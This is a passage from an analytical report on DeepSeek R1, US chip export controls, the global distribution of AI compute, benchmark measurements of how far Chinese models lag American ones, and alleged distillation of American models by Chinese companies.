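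R1 also came out when catching up was unusually easy. Training models to reason by reinforcement learning was new, and every company was still spending little on it. Amodei explains that at this stage, spending $1 million instead of $100,000 brings huge gains, so several companies with strong base models could produce good reasoning models at around the same time. He expected this to end quickly as companies raised their spending to hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Patel and colleagues also expected that matching a rival's reasoning model would take longer in future. Both forecasts imply that R1's $294,000 is much better evidence of what reasoning training cost in January 2025 than of what it would cost for later models.

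### How R1 could happen under export controls

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. Some people took R1 as proof that the restrictions had failed or were pointless. The chips DeepSeek had, and the dates when China could buy them, suggest a simpler explanation.

| Nvidia chip | When American rules allowed sales to China | DeepSeek and High-Flyer's estimated stock in January 2025 |
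|---|---|---|
| A100 | Until the 2022 controls | 10,000, bought in 2021 |
| H800 | From the 2022 controls until October 2023 | About 10,000 |
| H100 | Never | About 10,000 |
| H20 | Still allowed in January 2025 | Most of the remaining 30,000 |

The estimates are from Patel and colleagues, and DeepSeek's statement that it used H800s and A100s supports only some of them. The H100s are the most contentious. Amodei points out that any H100s DeepSeek had must have been smuggled, but also that Nvidia called DeepSeek's advances fully compliant with export controls.

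The H800 matters most, because DeepSeek trained both V3 and R1 on it. Nvidia designed it to fit the 2022 export rules. It calculates as fast as the H100, and the main difference is that it exchanges data with other chips more slowly. The US government closed this loophole a year later, but by then companies like DeepSeek already had chips, which last for years. Lennart Heim, who studies compute at RAND, an American research institute, writes in *Chinese AI Will Match America's* that these modified chips "enabled DeepSeek's rise". He supports the controls, so he is criticising how the government wrote them.

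AI Futures Project says that DeepSeek bought a large number of chips just before the sanctions took effect. That is true of the A100s, but DeepSeek bought the H800s after the first sanctions, which did not cover them.

DeepSeek therefore didn't need smuggled chips to train R1, and 2,048 chips was about a fifth of the H800s it probably had. Amodei argues that the export controls were never meant to stop a company from getting a few tens of thousands of chips. He thinks the important question is whether China can get the millions of chips he expects much stronger AI to need. He writes that it is possible to hide $1 billion of purchases but hard to hide $100 billion.

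This means R1 is consistent with the controls working, but it doesn't show that they work. Amodei sees DeepSeek's mixture of chips as evidence that the controls were working, arguing that without them the company would have had a fleet of only H100s. He may be right, but the controls still left DeepSeek with enough chips for R1. A better test would be whether Chinese companies struggled once they needed much more compute than they had been able to buy before October 2023.

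Amodei also claims that DeepSeek was not much shorter of compute than American companies. He guesses that its 50,000 chips put it within a factor of two or three of them. This now looks too low, at least for OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 386,000 H100s at the end of 2024, nearly eight times DeepSeek's number, and many of DeepSeek's chips were weaker than an H100. (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks trends in AI.)

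Patel and colleagues found DeepSeek job advertisements that boasted of access to tens of thousands of chips with no limits on use. But recruiters have reasons to exaggerate, and a company can have plenty of chips for its researchers' experiments and still have too few to train the largest models.

Others in China have complained more openly. The country's leading laboratories describe the scarcity of compute as a chief constraint and blame export controls for it, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that argues for tighter controls. It quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying American chips to China "huge, really huge". In January 2026, eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) reported that Chinese technology leaders were lowering expectations about catching up. Executives who want to buy Nvidia chips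 have a reason to stress the shortage, but the Chinese government would probably prefer them to say the opposite.

### Who has the chips now?

The American lead in compute has grown since R1. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, a share that had been falling. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70%, and Google alone had about a quarter.

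The 5% excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives Epoch's median estimate that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Google has about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world's compute, so the world has about 20 million and China's legal 5% is about 1 million. Adding the smuggled chips raises China's share to eight or nine percent. In October 2026, Epoch estimated from customs records that about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 had ended up in China and 72% in the United States. AI 2027's assumption of 12% for China in mid-2026 was therefore roughly right and, if anything, slightly high.

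These national shares understate how concentrated compute is in America. Epoch's estimates for individual American laboratories at the end of 2025 are:

| Laboratory | Compute in use (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
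| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI alone was using about as much compute as all of China had, including smuggled chips. But no single American laboratory clearly leads in the table, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind are too close for Epoch to be confident about which had more. Epoch is almost certain that Anthropic was well behind OpenAI, though its central estimate for Anthropic is still about two-thirds of OpenAI's compute. The compute gap between America and China is much wider than the gaps among the top American laboratories.

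China's own chips are unlikely to close the gap soon. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's main chip designer, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. The immediate problem is high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor running. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese factories expand. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. Multiplied together, the 2028 figures imply that without foreign memory Huawei would produce about 1% as much compute as Nvidia that year.

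Much of Huawei's earlier supply came from abroad. Heim says that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, made about three million chip dies for Huawei through a Chinese intermediary, in breach of the controls. He estimates that their combined computing power equals that of about a million H100s. This helps explain how Huawei overtook Nvidia in 2025 as China's main source of AI compute. The other reason is that Nvidia's official sales to China paused after Washington tightened the rules on the H20.

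Washington could narrow the gap itself by allowing more chip exports. In April 2026 Epoch reported that Nvidia was preparing to export the H200, a more advanced chip than the H20, to China. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American policy institute that opposes the sales, calculates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI compute than its own factories could produce until 2028 or 2029. The three million figure is the council's hypothetical, and it exceeds China's entire chip stock at the end of 2025, measured in H100-equivalents.

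Chinese laboratories can also get American compute by renting it abroad. Epoch AI explains that this is generally legal because the controls cover the sale of chips, not remote access to them. Anthropic cites *Financial Times* reporting that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models this way in Southeast Asia. The House of Representatives passed a bill to stop the practice in January 2026, by 369 votes to 22, but the Senate had not passed it by May.

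No source on DeepSeek's newer models is as clear as the V3 report. Anthropic repeats claims by the American government and the press that DeepSeek trained its latest model, as of May 2026, on advanced American chips banned from sale to China. If that's true, DeepSeek's position has changed since R1, which it could have trained entirely on chips it bought legally.

Some Chinese companies now train on Chinese chips. Meituan, best known for food delivery, says it trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 of them. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examined that claim in August 2026, along with leaked remarks about Huawei's systems by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. According to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, Chinese chips already run popular models and are starting to be used for training. But Epoch AI expects Chinese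 developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented.

### Training, experiments and copies

A laboratory needs compute to train a model, to run copies of it, and to run the experiments that show how to train it. R1 is good evidence about how much compute training needs, weak evidence about how much running copies needs, and almost no evidence about how much the experiments need.

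R1 showed that a company with far less total compute than a rival can still train a model to match one of the rival's. DeepSeek had perhaps an eighth of OpenAI's compute, yet it matched o1 in mathematics within weeks of o1's release. This was possible because even leading companies spend only a fraction of their compute on final training runs. Heim compares chips to production lines in a factory. A company with fewer lines can still make one excellent product, but it can't make as many units or try out as many new designs.

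R1's published costs leave out the experiments that came before the final training runs. Multi-head latent attention took a team several months to develop, according to Patel and colleagues, and DeepSeek tested its reinforcement learning on a smaller model before applying it to V3-Base. The chip-hours used for this work are unknown, but Epoch estimates that OpenAI used more compute in 2024 on experiments and other research than on final training runs. A laboratory whose final runs look efficient may therefore have used far more compute in total than those runs required. Experiments are also the use of compute that matters most for AI 2027, in which the leader's AIs need to test their ideas.

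R1 needed little compute to run for a model of its ability, so each chip could run more copies. But DeepSeek published the methods that made this possible, and a company with ten times as many chips can use them to run ten times as many copies. Heim, who expected Chinese models to match American ones in 2025, thought the more important American advantage was being able to run about ten times as many "AI workers", including AI researchers. In 2025 OpenAI used about half its compute to serve its products, which gives some idea of how many copies it could assign to research instead.

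Efficient methods don't make compute less valuable, either. If a new method halves the cost of training, a company could train the same model for half the money, but Amodei observes that AI companies usually spend the same or more to train a better model. OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, roughly three times what it spent in 2025, even though DeepSeek had published its more efficient methods.

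The margin of spare computing power that DeepSeek had in 2024 also shrinks as training runs grow. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The Huawei data centre could in principle repeat all of V3's training in a day and a half. A run a hundred times larger would fully occupy it for nearly five months, while Colossus 2 could finish the same run in about ten days.

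## How close have the leading laboratories been since R1?

Most independent tests since R1 have put the best Chinese models between four and eight months behind the best American models available at the time. The leading American companies were much closer to one another, and in spring 2026 four of them were within about two months of the best model. Some estimates of the Chinese gap range from three months down to almost nothing, but these mostly come from developers' own results, users' votes, or tests on which every good model now does well.

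### The releases after R1

Several Chinese companies released strong models after R1, and DeepSeek's were not always the best. The table lists the main releases with their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI calculates by combining results from many benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.

| Release date | Model | Company | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
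| 28 May 2025 | R1-0528, an update of R1 | DeepSeek | 142.2 |
| 13 June 2025 | MiniMax-M1 | MiniMax | – |
| 25 July 2025 | Qwen3-235B Thinking | Alibaba | 145.8 |
| 6 November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | 145.6 |
| 1 December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | 146.5 |
| 27 January 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | 148.2 |
| 7 April 2026 | GLM-5.1 | Z.ai | 149.9 |
| 20 April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI | 151.6 |
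| 24 April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | – |
| 16 June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | – |
| 16 July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | – |

The scores date from late May 2026, and a dash means that Epoch had not scored the model by then. Xiaomi, better known for its phones, has a series of its own, MiMo. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, an essay for the Asia Society, reports that in April 2026 four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter were Chinese. (OpenRouter is a service that gives developers access to many companies' models.)

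R1 looks a little weaker on this index than in DeepSeek's comparison with o1. In Epoch AI's data it scored 139.3, about three and a half points below o1. DeepSeek roughly matched o1 only with the May 2025 update, more than five months after o1 came out.

The later models are also more useful. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, claim that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, which is surely an exaggeration. They think Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had released by August 2026, can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that made Anthropic rich. (In an agentic task, the model works through many steps with tools instead of just answering a question.) Kimi K3 also has about four times as many parameters as R1. Moonshot puts the number at 2.8 trillion, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results*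 (2026).

### How to calculate a lag

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures the public lag between two companies as the time from the release of the first leading model that scored at least as high on the same measure to the release of the follower's model. Epoch's scores give the following result for Kimi K2.6.

1. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.6.
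2. The first American model to score at least that much was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5 and came out on 18 November 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 had fallen just short, with 150.0 and 149.7.
3. The time from 18 November to 20 April is 153 days, or about five months.

Other reasonable choices give very different answers. K2.6 beat GPT-5, so one could count the lag from GPT-5's release on 7 August 2025 and get 256 days. The scores are uncertain (Epoch's range for K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3), so one could instead treat differences of three points or less as ties. K2.6 would then tie with every American model released before 5 February 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex came out, and the lag would be 74 days.

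Tiny differences in score can also change the measured lag by months. GLM-5.1 scored 149.94, just under GPT-5's 150.00, so the strict rule measures its lag from GPT-5's release, which makes it eight months. If GLM-5.1 had scored a tenth of a point more, its lag would have been at least two months shorter.

The lag also grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better. K2.6 was 153 days behind at release. If no better Chinese model had appeared by 28 May, the lag would have reached 191 days. News stories about a Chinese model tend to appear on the day of its release, when the lag is shortest, so headlines usually make China look closer than averages over a longer period do.

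### Epoch's averages

Epoch has published separate averages for open models and for Chinese models. The two groups overlap heavily, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and by 2026 most of the leading open-weight models were Chinese. In earlier years the open group also included strong American models, such as Meta's Llama.

Epoch estimates that the best open model was an average of four months behind the best closed model between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, it measured how long it had been since the best closed model was no better than that day's best open model. Epoch's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

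The four-month average lag depends on a generous definition of "no better". Epoch recalculated the scores many times on random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as level with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of those samples. When Epoch required the open model's main score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months.

The gap in points also suggests a lag longer than four months. The best open model was on average 8 points behind the best closed one, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the frontier takes nearly seven months to rise 8 points.

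Epoch found that Chinese models lagged by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a minimum of four months and a maximum of 14. The lag peaked in May 2024, just before a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. Epoch treated two models as equal only if they were within one point of each other, a much stricter rule than the one behind the four-month average. This probably explains most of the difference between the averages. Every model that set a new record on the index in those years was American. As of December 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, which was then eight months old.

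The gap was steady in early 2026. When Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out in January, it was 6.0 points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, the best model Epoch had scored. Twelve weeks later, Kimi K2.6 was 6.1 points behind GPT-5.4 Pro. Moonshot had improved by 3.4 points and OpenAI by 3.5. Three days after K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro and the gap grew to almost 8 points.

### What government testers found

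The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, first tested DeepSeek's models in September 2025, comparing R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with four American models on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat V3.1 on almost all of them. Its lead was largest in software engineering and cyber, where it solved over 20% more tasks than V3.1. CAISI did not estimate the gap in months.

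CAISI's announcement was openly political, with the Commerce Secretary claiming that "American AI dominates". That is a reason to be careful with CAISI's conclusions, although its results don't all favor American companies. In December 2025, for example, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking did slightly better than GPT-5 on one set of mathematics problems but solved fewer software tasks than GPT-5 or Anthropic's older Opus 4.

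In spring 2026 CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the frontier, level with GPT-5. This time it used item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, treating AI models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(δ − θ)), so a model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, giving equal weight to the fields of cyber, software, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

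CAISI then converts the abilities to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time.

The overall figure hides large differences between tests:

| Test | Are the questions public? | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
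|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Yes | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Yes | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | Yes | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | No | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 78% | 60% | 44% |

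V4 Pro was almost level with the American models in mathematics and science, where all three got nearly everything right. It was far behind on the hacking challenges and on both tests with private questions.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied cyber abilities in more depth. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open models 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

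AISI tested the models on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. On these, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI also tested them on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. There, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older, and V4 Pro did worse than a weaker American model that was also seven months older.

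The longer test is closer to the research that matters for AI 2027, because both require carrying a plan through many steps. But AISI considers this test weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. AISI also can't tell whether a model stopped because it lacked the skill to hack the next machine or because it lost track of the plan.

In April 2026 two American models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. AISI warned that its estimate of 4 to 7 months doesn't predict how soon open models will repeat those jumps. In October 2026 GLM-5.3, then the best open model on Epoch AI's cyber index, was 6–7 months behind, according to Epoch's list of findings, *Open-weight models*. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so their figures don't prove that the gap grew over the summer, but they give no sign that it was closing.

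Epoch found a similar lag in a very different task, understanding photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and in September 2026 open models were about seven months behind.

The lag has therefore stayed within roughly the same range since R1, getting shorter on some measures and longer on others. It was longer in the years before. On WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, open models took more than a year to match GPT-4, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*.

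### Why other estimates are so much smaller

GLM-5.2 shows how much the choice of test matters, because several groups compared it with American models soon after its release in June 2026.

| Basis of the estimate | American model it roughly matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's own coding results | Slightly better than Claude Opus 4.7 (April 2026) | Two months or less |
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 3.4 months |
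| Short cyber tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Four months |
| All CAISI tests | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | Six months |
| Simulated network attack (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Nearly seven months |

The Artificial Analysis index, like Epoch's, combines several benchmarks, and yaroslavvb calculated the lag from it. The CAISI result comes from its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which also found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks. Testers from two governments therefore reached the same answer on those tasks, which makes the four-month figure one of the more solid ones.

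**Developers choose their own tests.** DeepSeek's results for V4 Pro made it look about two months behind, while CAISI's made it look eight months behind. CAISI had committed to its list of tests before seeing any results, which a company writing an announcement has no reason to do. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks when it released Kimi K3. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's best model, on 19 of them and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. American companies choose their benchmarks too, so any developer's own results are weak evidence.

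**Companies can tune a model to a public test** by training it on similar questions, even if they keep the test's own questions out of the training data. On the public SWE-Bench Verified, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Opus 4.6 scored 79%. On CAISI's private PortBench, they scored 42% and 60%. Epoch also reports evidence that open models do worse on private tests than closed models, and thinks the makers of open models may work harder at raising public scores. It therefore suspects its own four-month estimate is too low.

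Tuning to public tests can't explain the whole gap, because DeepSeek V4 Pro did badly on the hacking challenges in CAISI's table, which are public. PortBench and the hacking challenges are also longer and harder than most public tests, so part of the gap may come from difficulty rather than secrecy.

Once every good model scores above 95% in a mathematics competition, the competition can't show which is best. An average that includes many tests this easy will make models look closer than they are.

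**The way a tester runs a model changes its score.** CAISI measured R1 at 25% on SWE-Bench Verified, about half of what DeepSeek had reported. CAISI's scores on this test tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its instructions, tools and limits on how much a model can write. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower until CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. AISI made no special effort to raise the open models' scores, and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Some independent estimates of the lag may therefore be too long, though probably by less than the developers' estimates are too short.

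**Estimates of the lag usually leave out price.** On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost AISI $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28. A full attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus and $1.19 with V4 Pro. Someone with $85 could pay for about 70 attempts with V4 Pro, although that wouldn't help if it got stuck at the same step each time. A customer who wants the most work for a fixed budget might reasonably think DeepSeek was ahead.

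But American companies sell cheap models too. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini was almost as strong as V4 Pro in CAISI's tests. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared their costs, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. Much of V4 Pro's price advantage over Opus exists because Opus is a premium product.

Votes on Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, measure which answers people prefer. Most people there don't ask questions that only the best model can answer, so two models can split the votes evenly even if one is much better at hard tasks. Votes also reward a pleasant style.

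All of these problems affected the reaction to Kimi K3 in July 2026. K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's votes on front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see). Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) the next day. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that K3 had overturned the "conventional wisdom" of a six-to-eight-month lag, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

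K3 also did well on the Artificial Analysis index, which doesn't use votes of this kind, coming third behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic released Fable 5 in the first half of June, so yaroslavvb's rule would put K3 roughly four to six weeks behind. That is by far the shortest lag on a broad set of tests for any major Chinese release since R1.

A week after the release, the British and American testers jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack on average and completed it once in ten attempts, while the best American models reached step 28.5 on average. The testers also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser. The best American models used about 20 of the flaws to run any code they chose, the most serious kind of attack, and K3 did so with none.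 K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2. The study covered only cyber tasks and did not estimate K3's lag in months, but its results make it hard to believe that K3 had caught up in general.

Stanford University's AI Index 2026, an annual survey of the field, concludes that the performance gap between America and China has "effectively closed". State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* quotes this conclusion and adds that Chinese models had reached the top five on Arena, though none had taken and held first place. The conclusion is about performance, not time, and a model can be a few percent worse than the leader on most tests and still be six months behind, because the top scores on most tests are already close to the maximum.

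In the Asia Society essay, Graylin estimates that the lag has fallen from 12–14 months to "roughly two to three months". He cites "recent market data" but doesn't name a dataset or explain how he or anyone else derived a number of months from it. The OpenRouter ranking he mentions next measures popularity, which he attributes partly to low prices. Two to three months is close to what DeepSeek's own results imply for V4 Pro, and a little below the Artificial Analysis figure for GLM-5.2. His estimate is therefore a possible reading of the more favorable tests, but the essay isn't independent evidence for it.

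The tests most relevant to AI research are probably the long ones with private questions, which show the longest lags. They put the best Chinese models of early and mid-2026 about six to eight months behind. AI 2027 has DeepCent about six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026, so its guess about China was good, at least for released models.

### How close American laboratories are to one another

The lead in Epoch AI's scores passed between Google and OpenAI several times from November 2025 to March 2026, and neither company kept it for long.

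Google took the lead with Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November, and OpenAI took it back 23 days later with GPT-5.2. On 5 February, Anthropic and OpenAI both released models that beat the previous record. Google regained the lead two weeks later with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and OpenAI regained it two weeks after that with GPT-5.4 Pro.

The margins were small. GPT-5.2 beat Gemini 3 Pro by 0.3 points, which is about a week of progress at 14 points a year. The uncertainty in each score is several points, so Epoch can't reliably tell which model was better, and some of the changes of lead may be noise. But noise could change the order only if the companies were close.

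The same rule that gave 153 days for Kimi K2.6 also works for American companies. At the end of April 2026 it gave these results:

| Company | Best publicly available model | Release date | ECI score | Lag on release day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 159.4 | None |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 156.6 | None |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 156.2 | 56 days |
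| Meta | Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | 155.1 | 62 days |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 | 153 days |

Even Meta, the lowest-ranked of the four American companies, was less than half as far behind as Moonshot. OpenAI's lead had grown somewhat by then, with GPT-5.5 Pro nearly three points, or about ten weeks of progress, ahead of Google's best model. The table probably understates Anthropic's position, since it leaves out Mythos Preview, which was not generally available. In CAISI's tests, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were about level. Mythos Preview was better at fixing software and exploiting flaws in Chrome, GPT-5.5 was better at the hacking challenges, and they were almost equal on PortBench.

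This record is harder to reconcile with AI 2027 than the Chinese one. The scenario puts other AI companies three to nine months behind OpenBrain in late 2025. In reality, Google and OpenAI passed each other within about three weeks that winter, and Anthropic beat both their records less than two months later. If any American company had a lead like OpenBrain's at that time, it was in unreleased models.

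## How have Chinese laboratories kept up, and would those means survive secrecy?

Chinese laboratories have stayed within months of the best American models with far less compute, partly by learning from American companies that publish research and sell access to what they build. In AI 2027, OpenBrain stops publishing and keeps its best models in-house. Rivals could then no longer copy it through its products, and what they learned from its papers and former employees would soon be out of date. Chinese laboratories would still have their own research and whatever they share with one another. (They would also have the chips they buy or smuggle, which don't depend on what the leader publishes.)

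### Published methods, and knowing that something works

R1 drew on years of published American research. In 2017, Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and OpenAI published PPO, which DeepSeek later simplified to create GRPO. DeepSeek's V3 report credits researchers at Meta with the idea of training a model to predict several tokens ahead. By the time R1 was released, American companies were publishing much less. OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, data and training method.

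Reasoning models show how much a rival can learn without being told the method. When OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, it hid the model's full chain of thought and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons. But it disclosed that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning, and that the model kept improving with more of it and with more time to think. Every competitor then knew that the approach worked and was worth more compute, and 130 days later DeepSeek released R1.

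This kind of knowledge is most useful to a company that can run only a few large experiments. Suppose a laboratory has ten promising ideas, only one of which works, and testing each one ties up its spare chips for a month. Testing them in random order would take five and a half months on average to find the one that works. If a competitor's product shows which one it is, the laboratory can test that idea first and finish in a month.

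A leader that released nothing would take most of this help away. Some would remain, because everyone in AI 2027 knows that OpenBrain is trying to automate AI research. But other laboratories wouldn't know which training methods had produced Agent-4, or how well it worked.

### What distillation can transfer

In distillation, a developer uses a stronger model, the teacher, to train another model, the student. DeepSeek used this method to make small versions of R1, but a company can also distil a competitor's model if it can get access.

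1. The company writes prompts covering the skills it wants, or reuses its own customers' conversations.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers.
3. It removes answers that are wrong or badly written.
4. It trains the student to predict each token of the remaining answers from the prompt and the tokens before it.

The fourth step is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. For each token, the student receives a penalty of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token the teacher wrote. Raising p from 0.1 to 0.5 reduces the penalty from 2.3 to 0.7. Over many examples, the student learns to write roughly what the teacher would have written. It learns more if the answers include the teacher's reasoning, which is why American companies hide or summarize that reasoning and distillers try to recover it.

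A teacher model can also grade its student's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek had Anthropic's model, Claude, score answers against written criteria. Those scores could then serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. Such grading would help most with the tasks that R1's training handled badly, where no simple rule can check an answer.

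DeepSeek tested how well distillation works by training a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters in two ways. Reinforcement learning like R1-Zero's brought the model to 47.0% on AIME 2024. Fine-tuning it on R1's outputs instead brought it to 72.6%, not far below R1's own 79.8%, and took much less compute. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is efficient and effective, but that going beyond current abilities may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

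Distillation can't replace a strong base model. According to Caixin Global (2026), American security agencies allege that six Chinese companies extracted "billions of tokens" from American models. DeepSeek trained V3-Base on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even 100 billion distilled tokens would be less than 1% of that amount. The American models' answers could have taught Chinese models to use their knowledge better, but most of that knowledge must have come from elsewhere. The answers also don't show how American developers trained their models.

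Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations therefore goes too far when he says, in Mint's *American labs say China’s AI tigers are copycats*, that China is "in effect, stealing the weights". Someone who steals the weights has the whole model at once, as DeepCent does after it steals Agent-2, whereas a distiller has only a collection of the model's answers and must train its own model on them. That new model may eventually outperform the original, but only through further training that the distiller has to work out and pay for.

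Distillation also can't begin until the follower has access to the teacher model. If a leader uses a model internally for four months before releasing it, and a follower needs two months to distil it, the follower's version arrives two months after the public release but six months after the leader first had the model.

### What American companies allege

Soon after R1's release, OpenAI said that DeepSeek might have improperly distilled OpenAI's models. In a letter to a committee of the House of Representatives on 12 February 2026, it accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories, according to Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI also described Chinese companies combining data from its models with large-scale data cleaning and reinforcement learning, in a passage quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their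 data*. It made a similar accusation against Moonshot on 30 September, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

In a February post, Anthropic reported over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In a June letter to two senators, it accused Alibaba of using 25,000 fake accounts (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*). The largest figures are in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September.

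| Date of accusation | Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Not given | – |
| February 2026 | Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Not given | – |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | Over 13 million | Not given | – |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | 28.8 million | April to June | – |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
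| September 2026 | Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| September 2026 | DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| September 2026 | Z.ai | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
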